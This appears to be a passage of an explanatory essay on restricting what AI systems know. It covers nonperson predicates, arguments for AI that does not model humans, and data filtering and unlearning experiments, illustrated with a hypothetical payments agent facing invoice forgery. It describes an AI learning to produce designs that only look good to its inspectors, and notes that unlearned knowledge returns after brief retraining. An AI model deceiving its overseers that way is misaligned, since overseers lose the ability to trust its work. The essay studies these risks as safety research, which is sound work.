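An older proposal, from Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), restricts which computations the AI may run. Astronomers got their best predictions by calculating where each planet would be from moment to moment. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that tries to predict people as accurately as possible may similarly end up simulating them, perhaps in enough detail that the simulation is itself a person. If the AI tests millions of such simulations and deletes those that predict badly, it may be killing millions of people.

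Yudkowsky's remedy is a nonperson predicate, a test that the AI applies to a computation before running it. The test returns either "Definitely not a person" or "Don't know" (Arbital, *Nonperson predicate*).

| | "Definitely not a person" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| The computation is not a person | The AI may run it | The filter blocks it by mistake |
| The computation is a person | This must never happen | The filter blocks it correctly |

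The filter can work without a complete theory of consciousness, because it only has to be right when it clears a model. An AI could also use several filters and run any model that at least one of them clears. Yudkowsky hopes that a quick test would clear most of the models an AI needs, leaving the harder tests for models of actual people.

Blocking a program by mistake does no moral harm, but it can make the AI useless. Arbital gives the example of a filter that clears only rocks. It would never let a person through, but it would also block a weather forecast. A useful filter has to clear some complicated programs, including some models of humans, which an AI needs to predict what people will do. These are the programs the filter is most likely to block by mistake. A search for the most accurate model of a human may also find whatever loopholes the filter has. The commenter Bogdan Butnaru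 points out that the filter must also avoid creating a person while it checks a program, so it cannot run the program to see how it behaves.

In 2008 Yudkowsky admitted that he had only trivial nonperson predicates. Later work on personhood might help to build a better one. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward proposes that a person must have agency, self-awareness and a theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others. If that is right, a reliable test showing that a program lacks any one of these would be a nonperson predicate. But Ward finds the evidence on whether current AI systems meet the conditions inconclusive, so the test would often return "Don't know". It might also allow a program that can suffer without being a person.

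A nonperson predicate limits foresight less than a total exclusion does. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that the filter bans certain ways of considering a hypothesis but need not ban the hypothesis itself. Under this filter, the payments agent could not simulate a particular forger in detail, but it could still represent the fact that forgers exist and want money.

### The case for doing without human models

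Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that researchers should put more effort into advanced AI that does not model people. Their main argument is that people could check such an AI's work more reliably. For example, experts might inspect an AI's design for a city's transport system before anyone builds it. If the AI knows nothing about what convinces experts, a design that looks good to them probably is good. But an AI that has learned what they approve of may have produced a design that only looks good.

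Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's designs are good and 90% of the good ones pass inspection. If the AI has no model of inspectors, perhaps 10% of the bad designs pass too, so a design that passes has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI has learned to please inspectors and 90% of its bad designs pass, that chance is only 50%, the same as before inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a weaker version of the problem remains even without human models. Developers who keep rejecting odd designs and adjusting the AI may eventually select a version whose faults they cannot see.

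Kumar and Garrabrant also expect programming errors to do less damage in an AI that knows little about people. If a mistake reverses an AI's goal, they would rather the goal had been solving puzzles than satisfying human preferences. Outsiders can also put pressure on an AI that cares about human values by threatening what it cares about. And because people pursue goals, a system built to predict them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk is small.

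Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models has large drawbacks. It is hard to specify a useful task completely without relying on the AI to understand what people want, and hard to see how a machine that only proves theorems or manufactures materials would lead to a better future. Modelling people may also be the best way to do many jobs. Even tasks that seem unrelated to people contain information about them, because transport systems serve passengers and puzzles have designers. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video, but developers of language models train them on human text.

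Garrabrant defended the idea in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Garrabrant thought overseers might learn to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or people, but he had little hope that they could tell whether an AI already thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them. Shah mainly objected that human oversight teaches an AI about its overseers, so an AI kept ignorant of people would have to do without much of that oversight. He preferred to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

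### What the AI gives up in foresight

An AI that is not allowed to model people in detail cannot model manipulators in detail either. It can still count how often manipulation happens, but it cannot predict a manipulator's choices well, because they depend on what he knows about the people he is trying to fool.

Suppose the payments agent's approved models give it only the yearly rate of forgery. The company receives 10 genuine changes of bank account in each of 50 working weeks, and 10 forged ones over the year, so about 2% are forged. With the losses used earlier, a telephone call is worth its cost only if the chance of forgery is above about 3.6%, so the agent runs the quick check. But the forger sends all 10 forgeries during two weeks in August, when he knows that the finance director, who reads every payment report, is away. In those weeks, a third of the changes are forged, and the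 agent should call about every one. After a year of losses it could learn to be careful in August, but by then the forger may have switched to sending forgeries at Christmas.

This disadvantage disappears if one precaution works whatever the forger is thinking. For example, the company could refuse to pay any new account until the supplier confirms it in person, and the agent would not need to know why forgers prefer August. But the agent could understand why the rule is worth keeping once forgeries become rare only if its approved models included at least the basic fact that forgers target companies that pay them.

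A coarse model of people might therefore be enough for defence if its makers include the right things. A commenter on the conversation between Garrabrant and Shah proposed something similar, an AI with unlimited ability at physical tasks but the social understanding of a five-year-old. Such an AI might know that people lie for gain but still miss a fraud in which somebody spends months earning its trust.

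Other people or systems could also supply the missing predictions. A fraud team could tell the payments agent to call about every new account in August, or a second AI with no restriction on modelling people could send it warnings. The second AI would have the knowledge that the exclusion was meant to keep out, so this arrangement is safer only if that AI has less power to act on what it knows than the payments agent does. Its warnings would also give the payments agent evidence about people, which the agent could use to start rebuilding the forbidden model.

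Yudkowsky's own reply to the problem of connected facts is that an exclusion may not have to be perfect. Its makers could accept slightly worse predictions elsewhere and a little knowledge of the forbidden subject, as long as the exclusion served its practical purpose. If they wanted to keep the AI from reading a diary in the basement, it would not matter that the AI could count the frozen meals. An imperfect exclusion helps most when the knowledge needed for defence differs from the knowledge needed for attack. With forgery the two overlap, because an agent that can predict which false invoices would get past a check can use that prediction to write one.

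Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Arbital's entry that the behaviorist genie was too improbable to be worth thinking about until more urgent problems ran out. He would find it "shocking" if people gave up so much ability for safety, which he thought would require both very good coordination and the failure of every reasonable alternative. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is safe only as long as it does not think about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will probably cause harm in another way.

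The success of language models trained on human writing supports Christiano's first reason, at least for general-purpose systems. That reason applies less to an AI that predicts protein shapes, which loses little by knowing nothing about people. His second reason conflicts with Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about programming errors. They expect the first advanced AI to have undiscovered faults, and want those faults to do as little damage as possible. Christiano argues that developers should not rely on an AI with such a fault at all. Both can be right if developers use the restriction as a second line of defence and do not treat it as evidence that the AI is safe.

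Data filtering is the closest practical method to an epistemic exclusion, and it reduces a model's abilities far less because it targets only selected subjects. But filtering does not prevent the model from representing those subjects, so it may still learn to do so.

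## What data filtering and unlearning take from a language model

Besides data filtering, developers have two common ways of keeping a language model away from a subject, and both change a finished model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests about the subject. Unlearning alters it so that it no longer shows knowledge of the subject. The table shows all three methods applied to the payments agent.

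| Method | What the developers do | What the agent may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Reward the agent for declining to forge invoices | Everything it has read about forgery |
| Unlearning | Alter the agent until it answers questions about forgery badly | Much of what it has read, in a form it no longer uses |
| Data filtering | Remove text about forgery before the agent reads anything | Whatever the remaining text teaches |

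Refusal training takes away the least. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe it as a restriction on a model's outputs that leaves the underlying ability intact. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) suggests why behaviour is easier to change than knowledge. After the experimenters deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the models gave far fewer harmful answers and largely kept their general abilities. The experimenters could not isolate factual knowledge in this way.

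### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering removes more. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They wanted the models to be ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. As a proxy for that knowledge, they used a public set of questions on related but harmless biology.

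Their full filter has two stages. The first finds documents that contain at least two specialist terms from a keyword list, and the second uses a small language model to select which of those to remove. The stronger of the two filters they tested skipped the second stage and removed every document found in the first. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that included more specialist text. The weaker filter did the same in the main phase but used both stages in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

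Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On the original four-option questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did worse than an unfiltered one. In a harder version, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

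O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. They estimate that filtering resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as safeguards added after training, but note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms.

### The open-book test

A model can fail a test because its training data didn't include the facts, or because it lacks the concepts needed to understand them. O'Brien and colleagues ran an experiment that helps distinguish these causes. They had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a layperson but trivial for a layperson who had the summary. In the closed-book version, the models received only the question, and in the open-book version they also received the summary.

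The filtered models did well on the open-book version, so they could still understand and use the missing facts when somebody supplied them. They were like the medieval person who can follow an explanation of the air conditioner. This is unsurprising, since eleven out of twelve documents remained after filtering and presumably taught the models a good deal about cells, illness and inheritance.

The open-book test is weaker evidence about concepts than about facts. The summary made each question trivial, so a model could sometimes find the answer by matching words, without understanding the summary. A harder test would explain a concept to the model and then ask about a case the explanation doesn't mention.

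For the payments agent, the equivalent of the summary is a page on how people forge invoices. If the agent reads the page just before a forged invoice arrives, it may well apply what it read. But unless the agent has a search tool, somebody has to provide the page at the right moment. Even with the tool, an agent that mistakes the new account number for a typing error has no reason to search.

O'Brien and colleagues also gave the open-book test to models treated with Circuit Breaking, an unlearning method that alters a trained model so that text on a chosen subject no longer produces the internal activity it used to, while activity on other subjects stays the same. Filtered models with this treatment tended to fail even when the text they were given contained the answer. Circuit Breaking may therefore be a bad choice for an agent that has to defend itself against forgers, because a warning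 might not help it. It was also not a complete safeguard against misuse, since no combination of methods held up in every test.

### Filtering single words

A filter that removes whole documents misses sentences on the subject in texts about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove these as well. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, choosing medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. In the strictest version, a classifier marked each medical token and a placeholder replaced it, so a page about vegetable farming might lose only its remarks on food poisoning.

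Rathi and Radford measured the effect by working out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. Their largest filtered models had used about 30 times that amount with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with strict token filtering. A model learns a lot at the start of training and improves slowly later, so the token-filtered model was not 7,000 times worse at medicine.

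The filtered models also scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects.

When Rathi and Radford asked the token-filtered models common health questions, another language model rated the answers at least ten times less correct than those of an unfiltered model. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The model could produce medical words but almost never used them correctly. Since having a concept requires being able to use it, the model seems to have lacked medical concepts as well as facts.

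Rathi and Radford found, however, that a simple classifier fitted to the models' internal activity could separate medical from other text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. The difference was smaller in larger models. But the filtered models struggled to tell text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think that such models may mostly be separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to teach them to refuse medical questions. If that is right, a payments agent trained with this kind of filtering might detect that an invoice is unusual but be unable to tell a forgery from a rare but genuine one.

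Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens rather than whole documents because models can learn from fragments. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019 on English documents, a few of which contained scraps of French. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from these, which people could bring out with a suitable prompt. To remove the French, a document filter would have had to discard every English page with a French sentence in it. Similarly, a filter that looks for documents about forgery could easily miss a novel in which a clerk alters one cheque.

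### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

An unlearned model has already been trained on the material, so if it fails a test on that material, it may still retain the knowledge but no longer use it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets a demanding standard for success, requiring the model to behave like one retrained from scratch without the material.

Brief retraining can show whether a model meets this standard. Suppose developers try to remove 1,000 unrelated facts from a model by unlearning, then retrain it on 100 of them. If the model can now answer questions about the other 900, those facts must have remained in its weights, because the 100 it was retrained on gave it no information about them.

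Retraining on an unrelated subject gives even clearer evidence, because the new training data contains none of the lost knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered models' scores on the removed biology did not change, while Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* likewise finds that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after training on other, harmless data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation from networks that had learned logical clauses. When researchers erased one clause and then retrained the network on unrelated ones, the weights moved almost straight back along the path they had taken during the erasure.

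If a model relearns a subject quickly from texts on that subject, this is weaker evidence that it had kept the knowledge, because related knowledge could also have helped. The test needs a comparison with a model that had not previously been trained on such texts. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) makes this comparison for medicine, in models with up to about a billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data and then applied unlearning to some of the resulting models.

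At the largest model size, filtering alone raised error on medical questions by 1.27 on the study's scale, while filtering with unlearning raised it by 4.69. But the unlearned model needed only about one and a half times as much retraining as the filtered one to predict medical text as well as a model trained on all the data, so most of the additional ignorance was easy to reverse. Glarou and Jaggi got a much more lasting effect by training the model against medical text at regular intervals while it was still learning everything else. That model needed about 20 times as much retraining as the filtered one.

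The filtered model itself caught up quickly, which seems to conflict with the results in *Deep Ignorance*. One probable reason is that the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a medical article, which depends heavily on vocabulary and style. A model can learn these quickly and still know very little medicine, so it may do poorly when asked for particular facts, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

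In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked suppression during fine-tuning. They invented a language in which, in one version, every symbol had six interchangeable forms. They trained a model on the whole language, then on texts that used only three of the six forms. The other three soon fell from about half of the model's output to almost nothing. But when those forms appeared in a text, the model still read them correctly and predicted what came next about as well as possible. Its internal representations of them began to break down only after orders of magnitude more training. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model trained on two human languages and then on only one of them.

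This was further training on a narrower set of texts, not a purpose-built unlearning method. Such methods may damage understanding sooner, as Circuit Breaking does. Still, it shows that a model can stop producing something long before it stops understanding it. A payments agent in this state would no longer write forged invoices, as its makers intended, but could still expect them from others.

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to detect missing knowledge without retraining the model. It compares a model's internal activity on a question about a named subject with its activity on the same question without the name. When the subject was Harry Potter, removing the name changed the activity in much the same way from one question to the next. The changes had no consistent direction when the subject was an author invented for a test, whom no model could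 have read about. This held in all ten models examined.

After unlearning, the same measurements were moderately correlated with how much knowledge testers could recover, but the direction of the correlation depended on the method of testing. So the measurements cannot yet be used to certify that a model has lost something. They also deal with names, which are easy to remove from a question, and it is less clear how to remove forgery from a question about an invoice.

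### Larger models and leaky filters

In experiments so far, filtering has had more effect on larger models, although one might expect it to stop working as models grow more capable and learn more from whatever the filter leaves behind. Rathi and Radford found this for both kinds of filtering. Roland and colleagues found the same in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, after removing specialist subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They suspect that a small model improves mainly by learning general features of language, which it can get from any text. A large model would go on to learn details that only the specialist texts contain, so it would lose more when they are removed.

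Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, saw a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On one test, going from the smallest size to the largest improved performance on viral proteins only 36% as much in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones. On other proteins the figure was 99%. The 36% is a rough estimate, with a range of 13% to 60%, but it is above zero, so the filtered models got better at viral proteins, which they had never seen, by learning about other proteins.

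A modest amount of retraining on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. Larger protein models needed more retraining relative to their original training than smaller ones did, whereas Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed less. These results are hard to compare because Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data. So it is unclear whether missing knowledge gets harder or easier to restore as models grow.

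These results also depend on finding nearly all the text on a subject. Roland and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with only half of the training data labeled, so unlabeled specialist texts stayed in. The filtered models then did as well on the targeted subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. They also warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that get through.

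These language models are all much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The largest are those in *Deep Ignorance*, and O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they could answer about half of the original biology questions. Some companies say they filter the data for their most advanced models, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what it removed or how it had checked the result.

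The choice of subjects matters even more for the payments agent. Medicine and virology have their own vocabularies and journals, so a classifier can find most of what people write about them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for exact knowledge like this, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. Forgery involves both. How to imitate a particular bank's security paper is exact knowledge, and a filter could probably keep it from the agent. The idea that a stranger might send a false invoice to get money needs no technical terms, so it would be much harder to filter out.

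## Whether a model can form an idea its training data lacked

The payments agent might think of forgery by itself, even after a filter has removed everything written about it from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use missing facts once someone supplied them, but forming an idea without help is harder. A well-known argument in philosophy even implies that no one can acquire a truly new concept by learning.

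### Whether learning can add a concept

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning cannot add to a learner's expressive power, meaning the range of things it can represent. He assumed that people learn a concept by forming hypotheses and testing them. Suppose someone shows the payments agent a pile of documents and tells it which ones are "forgeries". To learn what the word means, the agent has to guess a rule, such as "a forgery is a document that someone made to pass as another person's", and check it against the pile. But it can only test a rule that it can already express. If the rule is right, the agent could represent forgery before the lesson and learned only a new word for it. Fodor accepted that people must therefore be born with the basic concepts from which they build all the others.

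Bayes' rule has a similar limit, as the payments agent's flagged batch of invoices showed.

The psychologist Susan Carey replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), and her main example is how children learn to count. Babies can keep track of three or four objects and can roughly compare larger groups, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Two-year-olds learn to recite the number words as placeholders, knowing only that "seven", for example, comes after "six". Over the next year or so they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Eventually they notice that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object. They then understand the rest of the words in the list, and can represent exactly seven for the first time.

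Critics, including Fodor, objected that the child can adopt the rule "one word further means one object more" only if she can already think it. This is a fair objection to the claim that her expressive power grew. But Carey still describes how a learner can come to use an idea she has never used before, and a developer who excludes forgery from the training data needs to know whether this can happen.

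A language model could be "able to represent" a concept in two senses. In the first, training could set the model's weights to values that encode the concept. Some possible weights would encode a concept of forgery, so the model can represent forgery in this sense before training starts. In the second, the weights the model actually has after training encode the concept. Fodor's argument limits which concepts a model can represent in the first sense. Exclusion is an attempt to limit which it can represent in the second, so we can't use the argument to determine whether exclusion will work.

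### Forgery as a combination

Fodor never denied that a learner can build complex concepts out of simpler ones, and much invention works this way. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) treats innovation as the appearance of new combinations of technologies, and finds traces of these combinations in the language of patents, sometimes decades in advance. Its model uses International Patent Classification codes as words, so it can predict that two codes will be combined, but it has no word for a technology that nobody has classified yet.

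Forgery seems to combine the concepts of copying, signing and false belief. Someone copies a supplier's invoice and whatever serves as its signature so that a company will falsely believe the supplier sent it. An agent with all three concepts can express the idea of forgery even if its makers removed every text about it. An agent with no concept of false belief could represent an invoice that looks like the supplier's and came from somewhere else, but not why anyone would make one.

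A model can have all the parts of an idea and still not form it. There are about 166 million ways to choose three concepts from 1,000, and nearly all of them are useless. So whether the payments agent comes up with forgery depends on whether something in its training or its work points it towards the right three.

### A city that the training data never named

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, were the first to show clearly that a language model can infer a fact its training data never states. They wanted to know whether a model could work out censored knowledge from hints scattered across many documents.

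In their best-known experiment, Treutlein and colleagues took a language model already trained on text about the world's cities and trained it further on documents about an unnamed city. The documents referred to the city only by a label, such as "City 50337", and gave only its distances from known cities. No single distance is enough to identify it. Paris and Lima are both a little under 5,900 km from New York, but only Paris is about 9,000 km from Seoul. Treutlein and colleagues then asked the model about the city without showing it the documents again or letting it reason step by step. The model could identify City 50337 as Paris and use this to answer further questions about the city.

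Models also inferred other hidden facts. After training on the results of single coin flips, a model could report whether the coin was biased. After training on pairs of numbers, it could state the function that connected them and work out the input from an output. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden structure was complicated.

"City 50337" resembles Carey's placeholders because it starts as an empty label and gradually gains content. But that content was Paris, which had appeared in many of the model's training documents before the experiment. Later work suggests that the process may be quite simple. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many such experiments the extra training essentially added one constant push to the model's internal activity, towards a concept it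 already had.

So deleting the sentence that states a fact may not stop a model from learning it if the evidence remains. If the payments agent already has the idea of a swindler, it might infer from a year of scattered complaints that swindlers sent some of the invoices. But the experiment provides no evidence that a model can form the idea of a swindler this way.

### Models that stop at a past year

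To test whether a model can form a missing concept, an experimenter must first be sure that the concept is missing. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date does not ensure this. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, using multiple-choice questions whose answers depend indirectly on later events. When simply told to forget, GPT-4o chose the right answer for the earlier date 50.5% of the time. When it was also told to think step by step, its accuracy fell to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the facts it was supposed to ignore.

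A vintage language model avoids this problem because its makers train it from scratch on text written before a chosen year. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest such model when it came out. It has 13 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

Levine and colleagues tested the model on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They measured surprise, or how badly the model predicted the text, in bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter). Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

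Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *A Language Model from 1913*. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries, and also tested talkie and a modern model, Llama 3.1.

| Model | Last year of training text | Surprise before that year (bits per byte) | Surprise after it | Increase |
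|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 model | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 42% |

The 1913 model gave each letter of an event's description a typical probability of about 42% for events before the model's cutoff and 33% for events after it.

The increase is weak evidence that the model cannot conceive of the later events, because an event can surprise a model simply by being news. Llama's surprise rises just as steeply, though Llama can hardly have lacked many of the concepts needed to describe the news of 2023 to 2025. Its figure rests on only 38 events, so the exact size means little. One event in the set is "The International Labour Organization is established", and a model from 1913 has the ideas of labour, organisations and things international but no reason to expect those words in that order. Luo and colleagues also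 included the year in the text they scored, so part of the surprise may come from an unfamiliar date.

Asking the 1913 model about the events directly gives similarly weak evidence. Its better conversational version gave the right year and another correct detail for only 6.2% of the 576 events from before its cutoff. Its training data probably covered many of the others, so its failure to describe a later event does not show that it lacks the concepts involved.

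The same caution applies to a smaller Victorian model. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model on texts from 1800 to 1875 and prompted it with words for modern inventions. It continued "computer" with an enlarged lung full of pus, and "internet" with the sea. Grigorian and Yaghoobian suggest that the model linked computing to statistics, statistics to records of deaths, and those records to diseased lungs. They treat the result as showing how Victorian ideas were connected. A simpler explanation is that the model is weak. When Luo and colleagues tested a model of the same size from this project, it failed to date and explain any of 394 events from before its cutoff. Grigorian and Yaghoobian also did not test whether the model could use an explanation of what a computer is.

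Levine and colleagues tested whether a vintage model can learn something new. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked them to write others. Each model had 100 tries at every problem. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, although they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus.

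Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. That is plausible, but people wrote about codes and about undoing an operation long before 1931, so the model applied an old idea in a new notation. This is impressive for a system that has never read about digital computers, but it falls short of forming the idea of a program.

### Later text that gets in

Vintage models can test this only if their training data contains nothing written after the cutoff date, and some later text nearly always gets in. Levine and colleagues admit that an earlier talkie with 7 billion parameters had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through modern introductions to old books or wrong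 dates in library records.

Luo and colleagues traced two of their own leaks to long-running publications. Their filter used a single date for each publication, which for a series could be the year it began. The model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 from an official series on American mineral resources that started in 1882. An early version of the model learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which started in 1789.

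Later stages of training also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used one modern AI model to grade talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern ideas out by building their model's example answers almost entirely from words in the historical source texts.

These leaks are small when measured by how many later events the models can recall. The 1913 model's better conversational version showed some knowledge of 0.6% of the events after its cutoff, or about seven of 1,168. But if only one token in 100,000 of its training text came from a later period, it would still have trained on 540,000 such tokens, enough to fill several novels. When a vintage model produces a later idea, it may therefore be repeating something from its training text. Leaks don't weaken the evidence from failures in the same way, because a model that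 fails despite training on some later text would presumably have failed without it.

### The rediscovery test

A vintage model would give much better evidence if it rediscovered a later idea from earlier text alone. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known test of this kind. As *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes it, researchers would give an AI everything people knew before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In *The Einstein Test* (2026), Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues also propose judging AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover scientific breakthroughs.

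The choice of idea matters as much as the date. Levine and colleagues suggest testing vintage models on inventions and discoveries such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. But people had written about helicopters since the 19th century, so a model that designed one would be improving on an old idea. General relativity has no clear starting date either, because Einstein published its central insight, that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, in 1907, years before he completed the theory. The examiner must also avoid revealing the idea in the question. The model should then show that it has the concept by using it to predict something that the older theory gets wrong.

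At least one person has attempted the test. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites Machina Mirabilis, a project by Michael Hla, as a recent attempt, but treats success as a future possibility. Hla's model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base version includes some data from after 1900. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the card for the variant behind the project's physics reasoning models, lists further training on physics texts from before 1905. By then Planck had introduced the quantum and Lorentz had published the equations that Einstein would reinterpret as special relativity. If one of these models produced something like either theory, the idea might have come from its training data. Hla has also trained a version from a base limited to text from before 1900, which would make a fairer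 test. Nobody appears to have shown yet that a vintage model can cleanly rediscover a major idea.

*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, tries a shortcut for testing modern models. It turns famous discoveries into puzzles without their usual terminology, so that a model has to derive the idea instead of reciting it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests that such disguises are hard to get right. In its experiment, a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two proposals reinterpreted an existing theory. The model did far better than chance when it could see the names in each episode, and no better than chance when the experimenters replaced them. The exception was special relativity, which it still got right every time because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever the variables are called. The experiment covered only five episodes, but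 in it the model seems to have relied on remembering the history.

Unlearning offers another way to test this. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making a model forget a result and whatever leads to it, then checking whether the model can derive the result again in a form that a computer can verify. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 20 classic algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They trained a model to stop revealing one of the algorithms, then gave it programming tasks that it could finish in time only with that algorithm or something equally fast. The model had 128 attempts for each algorithm.

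Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model without hints. The models often found simple ones, such as a quick way to locate the stretch of a list with the largest sum, which two of them found in over 96% of attempts. No model found Strassen's method of multiplying tables of numbers without hints. The method saves time by replacing eight multiplications with seven and some extra additions. When Zhao and colleagues explained it step by step, the largest model succeeded in 88.3% of attempts.

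Letting the models keep trying did not help them reach new ideas either. Feedback on failed attempts raised one model's average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, but the model recovered no algorithms beyond the ten it already could.

As the earlier experiments on unlearning suggest, the models may not have forgotten everything. Zhao and colleagues trained them to stop explaining an algorithm, but left programming tasks out of that training. For Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, the models still revealed something about it in 18% to 28% of the test questions. A model that "reinvents" the algorithm may be partly remembering it, so Zhao and colleagues treat their success rates as a rough upper limit on true reinvention. When the researchers left the models unchanged and only stopped them from writing an algorithm's name, the success rate fell by 23 percentage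 points on average, so some of the failures may come from losing a useful cue to memory.

### What new mathematics adds

These failures come from small models, and much stronger ones can now produce results no human had found. Epoch AI reported in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) that frontier models had solved open mathematical problems that year. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, many easy to state. One is whether 4 divided by a whole number above 1 always equals the sum of three fractions with 1 on top, as 4/5 equals 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

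When a model solves an open problem and nobody had written down a solution, it cannot have copied the solution from its training data. Such results are strong evidence that current models can find long and useful combinations of known ideas. A model that can do this could very likely also combine the ideas of copying, signing and false belief.

The proof is much weaker evidence that a model can form new basic concepts. The problem is stated in mathematical language that the model has read, and nobody has removed the relevant methods from its training data. A proof may define an object that no mathematician has used before, but it does so in older terms. Fodor would call that a combination of existing concepts. Carey might say that the model had gained a new concept if it went on to use the object in ways that were not obvious from the definition. A proof alone isn't enough to tell which of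 them is right.

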